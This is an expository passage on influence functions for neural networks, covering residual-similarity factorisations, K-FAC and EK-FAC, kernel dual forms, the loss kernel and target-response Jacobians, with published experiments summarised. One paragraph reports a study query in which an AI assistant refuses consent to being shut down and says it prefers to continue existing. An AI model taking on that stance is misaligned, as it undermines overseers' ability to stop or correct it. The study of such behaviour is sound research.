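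The simplest case is a kernel matrix that treats all classes alike, $K_{ba}=\kappa I$ with κ > 0. The influence is then κ times the inner product of the residual vectors, for which Heo and colleagues give the identity

$$r_a^\top r_b=p_a^\top p_b-p_{a,y_b}-p_{b,y_a}+\mathbb 1[y_a=y_b].$$

Here $p_{a,y_b}$ is the probability the network assigns to b's label on input a. If the labels agree, the product cannot be negative, because both residuals are at least zero for the shared label and at most zero for every other class. If the labels differ, the product is usually negative but small. Suppose there are ten classes and the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to every example's own label and spreads the rest evenly. The product is then 0.0111 for two examples with the same label and −0.0012 for two with different labels, so an example with the same label lowers the loss nine times as much as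 an equally similar example with a different label raises it.

The label-agreement rule of logistic regression can fail even in this simple case. Suppose a is a photograph of a cat, b is a photograph of a dog, and the network gives each a probability of 0.8 for fox and 0.1 for each of the other two classes. In the order cat, dog, fox, the residuals are (0.9, −0.1, −0.8) and (−0.1, 0.9, −0.8), and their inner product is 0.46. Training on a lowers the loss on b because it lowers the fox score for both. This can't happen with two classes, because examples with different labels then have no wrong class in common.

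A general kernel matrix also has off-diagonal entries, so raising a's logit for one class can change b's logit for another class. The inner product of the residuals therefore no longer determines the sign of the influence.

### What is exact and what is an assumption

The factorisation is exact for any differentiable network with this loss, at any parameter values, and with any matrix in place of $H^{-1}$. The choice of matrix affects how fully the similarity is separated from the residuals. A network's exact Hessian contains the residuals, so the similarity also depends on the training labels. The Gauss-Newton matrix for cross-entropy depends on the network's predictions and output gradients but not directly on the labels.

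We need the assumption when we treat the result as an estimate of the removal effect. In a linear model the feature vectors don't depend on the parameters, but in a network the output gradients do, so the similarity after retraining may differ from the one used in the formula. For example, if a hidden unit stops responding to b, it drops out of b's output gradient. The formula requires the retrained parameters to stay close enough to $\hat\theta$ for such changes to be small. If training stopped early, there is a further difficulty because $\hat\theta$ is not a stationary point.

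Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, deal with both problems by changing the question. They use a local objective that Bae and colleagues had proposed in 2022, the proximal Bregman objective:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell_a(\theta)+\frac\delta2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

The term $D_i$ measures how far the network's output on example $i$ has moved from its current value. It is the loss at the new output minus the linear approximation to the loss around the current output. For squared error, it is half the squared distance between the two outputs. Minimising the whole expression changes the weight of example $a$ while keeping the network close to its current outputs and parameters.

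At $\hat\theta$ each $D_i$ is zero, and so is its derivative with respect to the outputs. The second derivative of $D_i$ in the parameters therefore contains no term from the curvature of the network, and the average of these second derivatives over the training set is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix G. Differentiating the minimiser with respect to ε gives $-(G+\delta I)^{-1}g_a$. Influence computed with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix is therefore correct to first order for this local question, whether or not training had converged. A fresh training run could give a different answer. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss strongly nonlinear changes, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of weights that together carry out one computation) or a reorganisation of the network's whole representation.

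### The last layer and the layers before it

Most classifiers end in a linear layer. For a single logit, $u(x)=w^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ contains the activations that the earlier layers compute. The derivative of the logit with respect to w is $\phi(x)$, so the output gradient has two blocks:

$$\psi_i=\begin{pmatrix}J_\phi(x_i)^\top w\\ \phi(x_i)\end{pmatrix}.$$

$J_\phi$ contains the derivatives of the learned features with respect to the earlier parameters. In the lower block, the learned features take the place of the input features in logistic regression. If we freeze the earlier layers, only this block remains and the model is a logistic regression, as in Koh and Liang's classifier for dogs and fish. The upper block, which a model with fixed features lacks, describes how the learned features would shift in the direction that affects the logit.

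With the identity matrix in place of the inverse Hessian, the plain inner product is the sum of one term from the last-layer block and one from the earlier-layer block. With several classes, the last layer contributes $\phi(x_a)^\top\phi(x_b)$ times the identity to the kernel matrix, as in the simple case above. The full inverse Hessian also links the two blocks, adding terms that pair one example's learned features with the other's earlier-layer gradients.

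A network with one hidden layer shows what the upper block measures. Let each hidden unit k have incoming weights $v_k$ and an outgoing weight $w_k$, and let its activation be $v_k^\top x$ when that is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU unit). Then

$$\psi_a^\top\psi_b=\sum_k\phi_k(x_a)\,\phi_k(x_b)+x_a^\top x_b\sum_{k\text{ active on both}}w_k^2.$$

The first term compares the learned features. The second term is the inner product of the raw inputs, multiplied by the total squared outgoing weight of the units that respond to both inputs. If no unit responds to both, the second term is zero, even when the raw features are very similar.

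The sizes of the two terms depend on the relative scale of v and w. Take one unit with v = (1, 0) and w = 1, and the inputs (2, 1) and (1, −1). The activations are 2 and 1, so the first term is 2 and the second is 1. Doubling v and halving w leaves every output unchanged, but the terms become 8 and 0.25. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) cites this freedom to rescale as a reason why the size of a single weight or gradient may mean little.

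Curvature weighting corrects for the change of scale. If rescaling a weight multiplies its gradient by some factor, it multiplies the corresponding curvature by the square of that factor, and the two effects cancel in the weighted similarity. But the loss is flat along the direction of rescaling, so the Gauss-Newton matrix has no inverse without damping. Damping adds the same amount of curvature in every direction regardless of scale, so the correction is incomplete.

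### One dense layer

We can split the similarity further by looking at a single dense layer. The layer multiplies its vector of input activations, $\alpha_i$, by a weight matrix W. Let $e_i$ be the backpropagated error at the layer's outputs, $W\alpha_i$. Since a weight's gradient is its input times the error at its output, the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product $e_i\alpha_i^\top$. The inner product of two such gradients separates:

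$$\sum_{k,l}(e_{a,k}\,\alpha_{a,l})(e_{b,k}\,\alpha_{b,l})=(e_a^\top e_b)(\alpha_a^\top\alpha_b).$$

A layer therefore contributes to the plain inner product only if its inputs are similar for a and b and the two losses have similar gradients with respect to its outputs.

In the last layer, the error factor is the negative residual, $e_i=-r_i$. In an earlier layer, it is $e_i=-B_i^\top r_i$, where $B_i$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to that layer's outputs. The error similarity therefore depends on both examples' residuals and on how a change in the layer's outputs would affect each example's logits.

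K-FAC preserves this separation. Write $A$ for the average of $\alpha\alpha^\top$ and $S$ for the average of $ee^\top$, the two small matrices from which it builds the layer's block. Applying the inverse of the approximate block to a gradient V, arranged as a matrix, gives $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. For $V=e_a\alpha_a^\top$, the layer's share of the influence is

$$\frac1N\operatorname{tr}\!\left[(e_b\alpha_b^\top)^\top S^{-1}e_a\alpha_a^\top A^{-1}\right]=\frac1N\,\left(e_b^\top S^{-1}e_a\right)\left(\alpha_b^\top A^{-1}\alpha_a\right).$$

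This equality is exact for undamped K-FAC if A and S are invertible. The result is an activation similarity times an error similarity, each weighted by the inverse of its own uncentered covariance. Each factor has the same form as the Hessian-weighted similarity in linear regression, so common patterns of activation or error count for less than rare ones. K-FAC ignores curvature terms between layers, so the influence for the whole network is the sum of these products over its layers.

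To compute the errors that go into S, K-FAC draws a label for each input from the network's predicted probabilities, instead of using the training label, and backpropagates the error for that label. Averaged over labels drawn this way, $rr^\top$ equals the matrix of second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits, which the Gauss-Newton matrix requires. The training labels would give a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which Grosse and colleagues advise against.

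### Damping, EK-FAC and tokens

Each eigenvalue of the K-FAC block is the product of an eigenvalue λ of A, which comes from the activations, and an eigenvalue μ of S, which comes from the errors. Without damping, the corresponding eigenvalue of the inverse is $1/(\lambda\mu)$, which factors into $1/\lambda$ and $1/\mu$. Damping changes it to $1/(\lambda\mu+\delta)$, which does not factor into an activation term and an error term.

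Suppose A has eigenvalues 4 and 1, S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.25, and δ is 1. The table shows the weight of each combination of directions.

| Activation eigenvalue | Error eigenvalue | Undamped weight | Damped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.8 |

Let the activations along these directions be (2, 1) for a and (2, −1) for b, and let both errors be (1, 0.5). The weighted activation similarity is 4/4 − 1/1 = 0, so the undamped layer influence is zero whatever the errors are. With damping, the sum over the four combinations is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6 (leaving out the factor 1/N), and there is no longer a single activation similarity to multiply by the errors. Damping A and S separately would keep the product, but it would also add terms to the block that are not multiples of the identity.

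EK-FAC no longer gives a product, for the same reason. Its measured eigenvalues need not be products of an activation eigenvalue and an error eigenvalue, so their reciprocals do not factor in general.

Language models add another complication. A transformer, the usual architecture for these models, applies each dense layer at every token of a sequence. The gradient for a sequence is therefore a sum of outer products, one for each position. Under undamped K-FAC, the layer's share of the influence becomes a double sum over positions s in b and t in a:

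$$\frac1N\sum_{s,t}\left(e_{b,s}^\top S^{-1}e_{a,t}\right)\left(\alpha_{b,s}^\top A^{-1}\alpha_{a,t}\right).$$

The sum no longer factors into a single product, although each term is still one. Suppose that in sequence a, one context precedes "pepper" and another precedes "chips", while in sequence b the two words are swapped. If the two contexts have unrelated activations and the two words have unrelated errors, every term is zero, because no pair of positions matches in both context and continuation. Neither sequence then influences the other through this layer, even though they share the same contexts and continuations.

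This may help explain why, to the surprise of Grosse and colleagues, a training sequence had a significant influence on a prompt and its completion only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. The activation at a position encodes earlier tokens, while the error comes from predicting later ones. A sequence with the phrases in the opposite order may have no position where both factors match those of the query.

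The tokens in a sequence are also not independent, which affects the curvature estimate. The average squared gradient of a sequence of T tokens would be T times that of one token if the token gradients were independent with mean zero, and T² times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues suggest that gradients might be nearly independent across tokens in directions related to grammatical roles, but correlated over long distances in directions related to the topic of a text. They fit A and S as if tokens were independent, then measure the EK-FAC eigenvalues from gradients summed over the whole sequence.

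Because the gradient is a sum over positions and the curvature matrix has no links between layers, each influence can also be divided into shares for every combination of layer and token. A token's share differs from the effect of deleting that token, because its activation carries information from earlier tokens and its error carries information from later ones. For instance, if attention gathers the content of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may receive a large share.

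### A system the size of the dataset

K-FAC avoids inverting a parameter-sized matrix by approximating that matrix. If the network is close enough to linear in its parameters, we can avoid the inversion without this approximation by using the method that turns ridge regression into kernel ridge regression, with output gradients in place of features.

Stack the matrices $J_i$ of all N training examples into one matrix J with Nm rows, and let C be the block-diagonal matrix of the second derivatives of each loss with respect to its logits. The Gauss-Newton matrix is $G=\frac1NJ^\top CJ$. With a ridge penalty β, the kernel matrices between b and every training example, placed side by side, are

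$$\frac1N\,J_b(G+\beta I)^{-1}J^\top=J_bJ^\top\left(CJJ^\top+N\beta I\right)^{-1}.$$

The left side inverts a p × p matrix, and the right side inverts an Nm × Nm matrix. The parameters appear on the right only through inner products of output gradients, which form the empirical neural tangent kernel. For squared error, C is the identity, and the right side reduces to the kernel ridge weights.

Sun and Valaee reach a system of this kind by a change of variables. They replace the network with its linear approximation around reference parameters θ′, usually the initial ones, and penalise the distance from θ′. Because the gradient is zero at the minimum, the trained parameters satisfy

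$$\hat\theta-\theta'=\frac{1}{N\beta}\sum_iJ_i^\top r_i.$$

Training has therefore moved the parameters by a weighted sum of output gradients, where each example's coefficients are its residuals divided by Nβ. To find the effect of deleting a, we only need to find how these coefficients change. The coefficients of a become zero, so we solve only for those of the remaining examples, and the system gets smaller as we delete more data.

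In one test, Sun and Valaee used a linearised network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and ten outputs, about 2.9 million parameters in total, and a training set of 2,000 digit images. The dual system had at most 20,000 unknowns. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the images and compared both forms of influence with retraining. The two forms came about equally close to the retrained parameters, and the dual form was generally faster. The timings exclude computing the kernel matrix, which is reasonable if many deletions share it. With a million training examples and 1,000 classes, the dual system would have a billion unknowns.

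The theory also requires the output gradients of all training examples to be linearly independent, which rules out exact duplicates. More importantly, the network must behave like its linear approximation throughout training. Sun and Valaee trained an ordinary network and its linearisation side by side on 10,000 images of 3s and 8s. A strong penalty kept the two close and made both forms of influence more reliable, but it lowered test accuracy. Sun and Valaee suggest fine-tuning as a better setting, because a pretrained model's parameters may then stay near their starting point.

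### Very wide networks

A network can also stay close to its linear approximation if it is very wide, because each weight then needs to move only slightly to fit the data, and the kernel hardly changes during training. Zhang and Zhang analysed this case for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They fixed the outgoing weights at random signs, scaled by the square root of the width, and trained only the incoming weights, using squared error and a penalty on their distance from initialisation.

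With the outgoing weights fixed, only the second term of the one-hidden-layer formula remains. The sum of squared outgoing weights becomes the fraction of hidden units that are active on both inputs. For inputs of length 1 at an angle ω, that fraction approaches (π − ω)/2π as the width grows, so the kernel becomes

$$k(x_a,x_b)=\cos\omega\;\frac{\pi-\omega}{2\pi}.$$

The gradient kernel falls from 0.5 for identical inputs to 0.17 for inputs 60 degrees apart and to zero for inputs at a right angle. Zhang and Zhang prove that in the infinite-width limit, the influence of a on b converges to the kernel ridge form, which is the product of two residuals and one entry of the kernel weights.

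They also bound the gap between the trained network and the kernel prediction. For a fixed penalty, their proof requires a width that grows as the tenth power of the number of training examples, so their networks, with at most 80,000 hidden units for 5,000 images, are probably far too narrow for the guarantee to apply. For the 40 most influential images, the kernel formula for exact deletion still had a correlation above 0.96 with leave-one-out retraining.

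The kernel form also gives a simple limit on how good the first-order estimate can be. The leverages depend on the diagonal entries of $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where λ is the ridge penalty. No diagonal entry can exceed the largest eigenvalue, so every leverage is at least

$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. The first-order estimate omits at least this fraction of the main term in the exact effect. If λ equals $\lambda_{\min}$, it omits at least half.

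The error also varies between examples. Zhang and Zhang model the data as a mixture of clusters and show that their bound on the error is larger for examples from rare clusters when the penalty is strong enough. This agrees with leverage in linear regression, where an example with few close neighbours determines more of its own prediction.

They used the same theory to track influence during training after flipping 40% of the labels. Early on, correctly labelled images were the most influential for most test images. Mislabelled images became the most influential as the model began to fit them, and their influence declined once it had. The kernel is constant in this regime, so the shift must come from changes in how closely the model fits the labels.

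The constant kernel is also the main limitation of the analysis. The similarity in the formula depends only on the angle between two inputs, so training cannot make the network treat two dissimilar photographs of a dog as alike. Networks of ordinary width do learn features, so their output gradients change during training.

### Shared words or shared ideas

Grosse and colleagues studied what this learned similarity responds to in language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They used damped EK-FAC and included only the weights of the dense layers, leaving out attention. For each query, they searched for the training sequences that most increased the probability of a given completion.

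In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were unrelated to its meaning. One was a news report on a government coalition that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top sequences were conceptually related to the query. Grosse and colleagues found the same tendency in role-play, programming and mathematical reasoning, and between languages.

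Total influence was spread about evenly over the layers, but the type of similarity it reflected varied with depth. Influence in the lowest and highest layers followed the wording more closely, while influence in the middle layers reflected more abstract patterns.

For the shutdown query, the researchers searched only the 10,000 sequences that scored highest on TF-IDF, a formula that gives more weight to rare words shared with the query. The filter does not use the model, so it cannot explain the difference between model sizes. But it excludes sequences that express the same idea in other words, so it may miss the most abstract cases. The unfiltered searches reused each training gradient for many queries, but still covered only part of the pretraining data.

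These results date from 2023, and even the 52-billion-parameter model was much smaller than the largest of its time. They show which sequences receive high scores, but not how the model would behave if trained without them, since retraining a model that large for every sequence was infeasible. Sindlinger and colleagues' later results on much smaller models also suggest caution, because many high-scoring sentences shared only part of the relevant property with the test sentence.

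### Shared computation

Two examples might also be similar because the network uses the same circuit for both. If the network instead handles two tasks with entirely separate sets of parameters, the gradients of examples from different tasks have no non-zero entries in common, and the Hessian has no non-zero entries linking the two sets. The inverse Hessian has none either, so the formula gives zero influence between the tasks, regardless of the residuals or how similar the inputs look.

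Adam and colleagues tested this prediction with a related measure, the loss kernel. They sampled many random parameter settings near the trained ones, favouring those with low training loss, and recorded the loss on every example at each setting. The loss kernel of a and b is the covariance of their losses across these settings. It is large when the same perturbations raise both losses.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, explain how this covariance relates to influence. If the settings have a probability proportional to $\exp(-\tau L(\theta)-\frac\gamma2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2)$ and L is close to quadratic, they are approximately Gaussian with covariance $(\tau H+\gamma I)^{-1}$. Treating each loss as linear in the parameters gives

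$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_a,\ell_b)\approx g_a^\top(\tau H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_b=\frac1\tau\,g_a^\top\left(H+\frac\gamma\tau I\right)^{-1}g_b.$$

To first order, the loss kernel is therefore a multiple of damped influence, with damping γ/τ. The actual covariance also includes higher-order effects that the influence formula leaves out.

Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to perfect accuracy on addition and division modulo 97, where results wrap round to 0 after 96. They computed the loss kernel for 10,000 problems, half from each task. Covariances between the tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. When they mapped the problems by similarity, each task formed a cluster. Problems that divide zero by another number, where the answer is always zero, formed a small third cluster.

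This result matches what the theory predicts for separate circuits, but it does not establish that the network has them. Adam and colleagues note that they do not understand the network well enough to check whether its two tasks meet the theoretical condition. Keenan and colleagues, however, cite the experiment as evidence that influence captures reliance on distinct circuits. The addition and division problems also had no input tokens in common, so a measure that only compared tokens would have separated the two tasks too. It might also have picked out the divisions of zero, which all begin with the same token. A stronger test would use the same number tokens for both tasks and vary only the operation.

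Their second experiment, which did not split the inputs in this way, used Inception-v1, an image classifier from 2014, and 10,000 validation photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Adam and colleagues divided each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses to remove differences in scale. A photograph's nearest neighbours sometimes resembled it in texture or colour, sometimes in shape or layout, and sometimes in subject. More broadly, the similarities followed WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Animals separated from objects, and dogs, birds and insects each formed their own group.

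None of this structure was present before training. It appeared first as a broad split between animals and things and became finer later, so the similarity reflects more than the pixels. But the labels may account for some of the similarity. Two photographs with the same label have aligned residual vectors, and photographs of two dog breeds may too, if the network confuses both with the same third breed. Because the loss kernel compares losses, aligned residuals can raise the similarity of two images even if the network computes their features quite differently.

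## The residual as a separate factor

To separate the training example's residual from the similarity, Geertsema and Geertsema move the example's target slightly instead of deleting the example. They then work out how the model's predictions change after refitting.

Write $q_b$ for the model's prediction on b, which can be a logit, a probability or any other smooth function of the parameters. The target-response Jacobian J contains the derivative of every prediction with respect to every training target:

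$$J_{ba}=\frac{\partial q_b}{\partial y_a}.$$

Each row of J gives one prediction's sensitivity to all the training targets, and each column gives one target's effect on all the predictions. In linear regression, J at the training inputs is the hat matrix. For other models, Wei and colleagues defined the same derivative at the training inputs in 1998 and called it generalized leverage. *Power logit regression for modeling bounded data* (2022) uses it to find observations that strongly affect their own predicted values. Geertsema and Geertsema extend the derivative to new inputs, compute it for neural networks and compare it with the results of refitting.

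### One condition, two derivatives

Give each example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in ordinary training, and let R(θ) be any penalty on the parameters. At the trained parameters, the gradient of the objective is zero:

$$\frac1N\sum_iw_i\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta,y_i)+\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0.$$

This condition must still hold after we change a's target or a's weight and refit. Differentiating it with respect to each in turn gives two equations for the response of the parameters:

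$$H\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial y_a}+\frac1N\frac{\partial\nabla\ell_a}{\partial y_a}=0,\qquad H\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_a}+\frac1N\nabla\ell_a=0.$$

Here H includes the curvature of the penalty. For squared error, logistic loss and Poisson loss, the gradient of a's loss is $-r_a\psi_a$, where $\psi_a$ is the output gradient. The residual rises one for one with the target, so the derivative of this gradient with respect to $y_a$ is $-\psi_a$. Substituting both and solving gives

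$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial y_a}=\frac1NH^{-1}\psi_a,\qquad \frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_a}=r_a\,\frac1NH^{-1}\psi_a.$$

The two responses differ only by the factor $r_a$. Taking the inner product of each with the gradient of $q_b$ turns them into changes in the prediction:

$$\frac{\partial q_b}{\partial w_a}=r_a\,J_{ba}.$$

The left side is $a$'s influence on $b$'s prediction, the rate at which the prediction changes as $a$'s weight increases. Removing $a$ reduces its weight from 1 to 0, so the first-order change in the prediction is $-r_aJ_{ba}$.

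If $q_b$ is the model's output on b, then $J_{ba}$ equals the Hessian-weighted similarity $h_{ab}$. The factor $h_{ab}$ in the product $r_ar_bh_{ab}$ therefore measures how b's output responds to a change in a's target. Multiplying it by $r_a$ gives the response to a change in a's weight, and multiplying that by $r_b$ estimates how removing a affects b's loss.

The identity is exact at any stationary point with an invertible Hessian, even if the network is far from linear. It also holds if we replace the Hessian $H$ on both sides with an invertible approximation, such as the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. The step that compares the two gradients does not use $H$, so the replacement leaves the factor $r_a$ unchanged.

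For other losses, the multiplier is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, divided by the derivative of that slope with respect to the target. In a probit model, the gradient has an extra factor that depends only on the score. This factor cancels in the ratio, so the multiplier is again the residual.

With several classes, each training example has one target entry per class, and J has a separate sensitivity $J_{ba,k}$ for each entry k. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum over classes of $-r_{a,k}\psi_{a,k}$, so

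$$\frac{\partial q_b}{\partial w_a}=\sum_kr_{a,k}\,J_{ba,k}.$$

If the predictions are b's logits, these sensitivities are the entries of the kernel matrix $K_{ba}$ from the previous section. The target entries must still sum to 1 after the label changes, so only differences between the sensitivities matter.

### Deletion as a change of target

To first order, removing a changes b's prediction by $-r_aJ_{ba}$. Geertsema and Geertsema interpret this change as the effect of moving a's target by $-r_a$, which puts the target on the model's current prediction for a.

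The five-point regression from earlier shows the limits of this interpretation. Point 4 has a target of 5 and a prediction of 29/7, or about 4.14. Moving the target to that prediction and refitting lowers the prediction for point 3 by 6/49, or about 0.122, which is the influence estimate. Deleting point 4 lowers it by 0.286. The estimate is smaller because point 4 stays in the dataset after its target moves, which keeps the fit closer to 4.14 than it would be without the point.

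Setting point 4's target to 3 has exactly the same effect as deleting the point. The model trained without point 4 predicts 3 for it. With a target of 3, point 4 has a residual of zero under that model and contributes no gradient, so adding it back doesn't change the fit. Changing the target from 5 to 3 lowers the prediction for point 3 by 2 × 1/7 = 0.286, as deletion does. The same argument works in logistic regression if we allow labels between 0 and 1. In the spam filter, deleting email a has the same effect as changing its label from 1 to about 0.38, the probability that the retrained model gives it. The influence formula corresponds to changing the label only to 0.5, the probability under the original model.

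When the model fits an example perfectly, the residual is zero, so the example has no influence. The model's predictions may still depend strongly on its target. A straight line through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), for instance, leaves both residuals at zero, so neither point influences the prediction at x = 2. But raising the second target from 1 to 2 raises that prediction from 2 to 4, so the corresponding entry of J is 2.

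A residual can therefore be zero for two reasons. The other examples may already determine the right prediction, in which case deleting this one changes nothing. Or the model may fit the example only because it trained on it, in which case the left-out residual can be large. In *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022) computed left-out residuals for the kernel that describes an infinitely wide five-layer network. They used 20,000 images and replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. Their model fit every training label exactly, so its training residuals and first-order influences were all zero. Its leave-one-out error still rose with the share of random labels and matched the error on test images almost perfectly.

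### Three ways to mispredict a change of target

Some researchers use influence to decide which labels to change. In a 2023 study cited by Geertsema and Geertsema, Richardson and colleagues ranked training examples by their influence on a measure of fairness, then flipped the labels of the highest-ranked ones. If we change a's target by δ, the first-order change in b's prediction is $J_{ba}\delta$. Using influence in place of J gives $r_aJ_{ba}\delta$, and the extra residual causes three kinds of error.

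The predicted changes shrink as the model fits its training data better, which Geertsema and Geertsema call interpolation collapse. If all residuals go to zero while J stays bounded, influence predicts that changing the targets will have no effect. Kernel ridge regression behaves this way as its penalty goes to zero.

Residuals of mixed sign also make the predicted direction unreliable, which they call direction washout. Suppose we pick a training example at random and change its target by a random amount with mean zero, independent of the example. Across such changes, the correlation between the two predicted shifts in $q_b$ is

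$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}},$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the training residuals, each weighted by $J_{ba}^2$. The weights make the residuals of the targets that matter most to $q_b$ count the most. If a prediction depends equally on four targets with residuals of 2, −1, 1 and −1, the correlation is only 0.19. If all four residuals were 2, it would be 1. A model that fits well usually overpredicts about as much as it underpredicts, so μ tends to be small.

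With more than two classes, influence is also blind to which class a label moves to. Geertsema and Geertsema call this true-class collapse. If t is the recorded class of a, the softmax identity becomes

$$\frac{\partial q_b}{\partial w_a}=(1-p_{a,t})\,J_{ba,t}-\sum_{k\neq t}p_{a,k}\,J_{ba,k}.$$

The influence formula gives a positive coefficient only to the recorded class and doesn't depend on the new label. Suppose the model gives a training photograph labelled cat probabilities of 0.9 for cat, 0.06 for dog and 0.04 for fox, and a test prediction has sensitivities of −0.1, 0 and 0.3 to the three target entries. According to J, moving 0.2 of the label from cat to dog raises the test prediction by 0.02, while moving it from cat to fox raises it by 0.08. The influence is −0.022 in both cases.

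To compare influence with a change of label, we must also choose how much weight corresponds to the change. Geertsema and Geertsema treat moving a share δ of the label as giving the example an extra weight of δ. In the example, this predicts a shift of −0.0044 whichever of the two labels receives the share. The sign is wrong because extra weight on the photograph moves the model towards cat, while both label changes move it away.

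The same residual appears in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), a widely used attribution method. TRAK approximates a network with a linear model, using randomly projected gradients and a few trained networks, and then applies the one-step deletion formula for logistic regression. The score for a training example contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of its correct label. Geertsema and Geertsema expect TRAK to share all three weaknesses when used to forecast changes of target, but they did not test this.

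### Comparison with refitting

To test these predictions, Geertsema and Geertsema needed a measure that is sensitive to scale. The linear datamodeling score of Park and colleagues measures how well attribution scores rank the model's outputs after training on different random subsets of the data. Dividing every attribution score by 100 wouldn't change the ranking, so the linear datamodeling score can't detect when the predicted outputs have shrunk towards zero.

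Geertsema and Geertsema instead calculate an R² for each prediction. They change the training targets many times, refit after each change, and compare the actual shifts in the prediction with the estimated ones. R² is 1 minus the mean squared error of the estimates divided by the variance of the actual shifts. A perfect method scores 1, and a method that always predicts the average shift scores 0. The score also splits into parts:

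$$R^2=\rho^2-(\alpha-\rho)^2-\beta^2.$$

Here ρ is the correlation between estimated and actual shifts, α is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by that of the actual shifts, and β is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the actual shifts. Rescaling the estimates therefore cannot raise R² above ρ².

The tests used four datasets. Friedman #1 is an artificial regression problem with ten features. MAGIC contains simulated gamma-ray telescope data, HIGGS comes from particle physics, and MNIST contains the digit images mentioned earlier. Every network had one hidden layer of smooth tanh units, 128 of them for HIGGS and 64 for the others. Geertsema and Geertsema trained each network with an L2 penalty on the parameters until its gradient was almost zero. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

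Each test changed the target of one training example. On Friedman #1, the target moved up or down by 0.1 to 1 standard deviation. On MAGIC and HIGGS, a label of 0 or 1 moved by 0.01 to 0.30 towards the other class. On MNIST, a probability of 0.01 to 0.30 moved from the true class to another class chosen at random. There were 100 changes per seed on the first three datasets and 20 on MNIST, where refits took longer. The table gives medians over predictions, averaged over the seeds. Its last two columns are for influence computed with the exact Hessian.

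| Data | Training examples | Parameters | R² of J | R² of J, Gauss-Newton | R² of influence | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #1 | 2,000 | 769 | 0.998 | 0.928 | −0.416 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| MAGIC | 14,265 | 769 | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.203 | −0.08 | 0.30 |
| HIGGS | 1,000,000 | 3,841 | 0.991 | 0.956 | −0.208 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | about 41,000 | 0.924 | 0.739 | −0.203 | −0.37 | 0.10 |

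J came close to the refits on all four datasets, while influence did worse than predicting the average shift. On the first three, influence's correlation with the actual shifts was near zero, as direction washout implies. On MNIST, the networks gave a typical training image a probability of about 0.92 for its true class, so the residuals were small and influence's estimated shifts were about a tenth of the right size. The correlation there was negative. Reversing the sign chosen for converting labels to weights would make it positive, but R² would still be negative for every seed.

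Influence's R² of −0.416 on Friedman #1 has little meaning beyond its sign, because the residual in regression has the units of the target. Measuring the target in larger units would shrink the influence estimates and bring the R² closer to zero. A close fit also shrinks the estimates, which is easier to see in a kernel ridge regression on the same kind of data. J is exact there, so its R² was 1 at every penalty. Influence had an R² of 0.131 at a penalty of 0.1 and −0.002 at a penalty of 0.000001, where it predicted almost no change.

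Replacing the exact Hessian with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix lowered J's R² by 0.04 to 0.07 on the first three datasets and from 0.92 to 0.74 on MNIST. The penalty kept the residuals from vanishing, so the curvature term that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits remained in these networks even after training to convergence. The residual identity held just as exactly with the approximate matrix, so checking it does not reveal that J has become less accurate.

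Geertsema and Geertsema also tested changing many targets at once. The California Housing dataset records the median house value in 20,640 districts but caps it at about $500,000, so 965 districts share one value. They trained a network on three quarters of the districts, raised the capped training values by 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and refitted each time. Across the 5,160 held-out districts, using a single seed, R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 for J and between 0.21 and 0.27 for influence. Influence probably did better here than in the other tests because the capped values are the highest in the data. A smooth model tends to underpredict such values, so more of the residuals that matter would have had the same sign.

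### A question influence was not built to answer

None of these scores measures how well influence predicts the effect of removing an example, which needs separate tests. Geertsema and Geertsema stress that influence correctly measures sensitivity to an example's weight. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* notes that the right perturbation for a sensitivity analysis is not always obvious, and here the result depends on whether the weight or the target is perturbed.

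Influence functions can also answer the question about targets if we apply them differently. Koh and Liang estimated the effect of altering a training example by removing the old version and adding the new one, and noted that the same approach works for changes in the label. Suppose a's target changes from $y_a$ to $y_a'$, and write $g_a'$ for its gradient with the new target. The estimated shift in the parameters is

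$$\frac1NH^{-1}(g_a-g_a')=\frac{y_a'-y_a}{N}\,H^{-1}\psi_a.$$

The model's prediction cancels when one residual is subtracted from the other, leaving the parameter shift that J uses. Koh and Liang's approach would therefore have given the same forecasts as J in the refitting tests. The low scores came from using the influence of a single weight to approximate the effect of changing a target.

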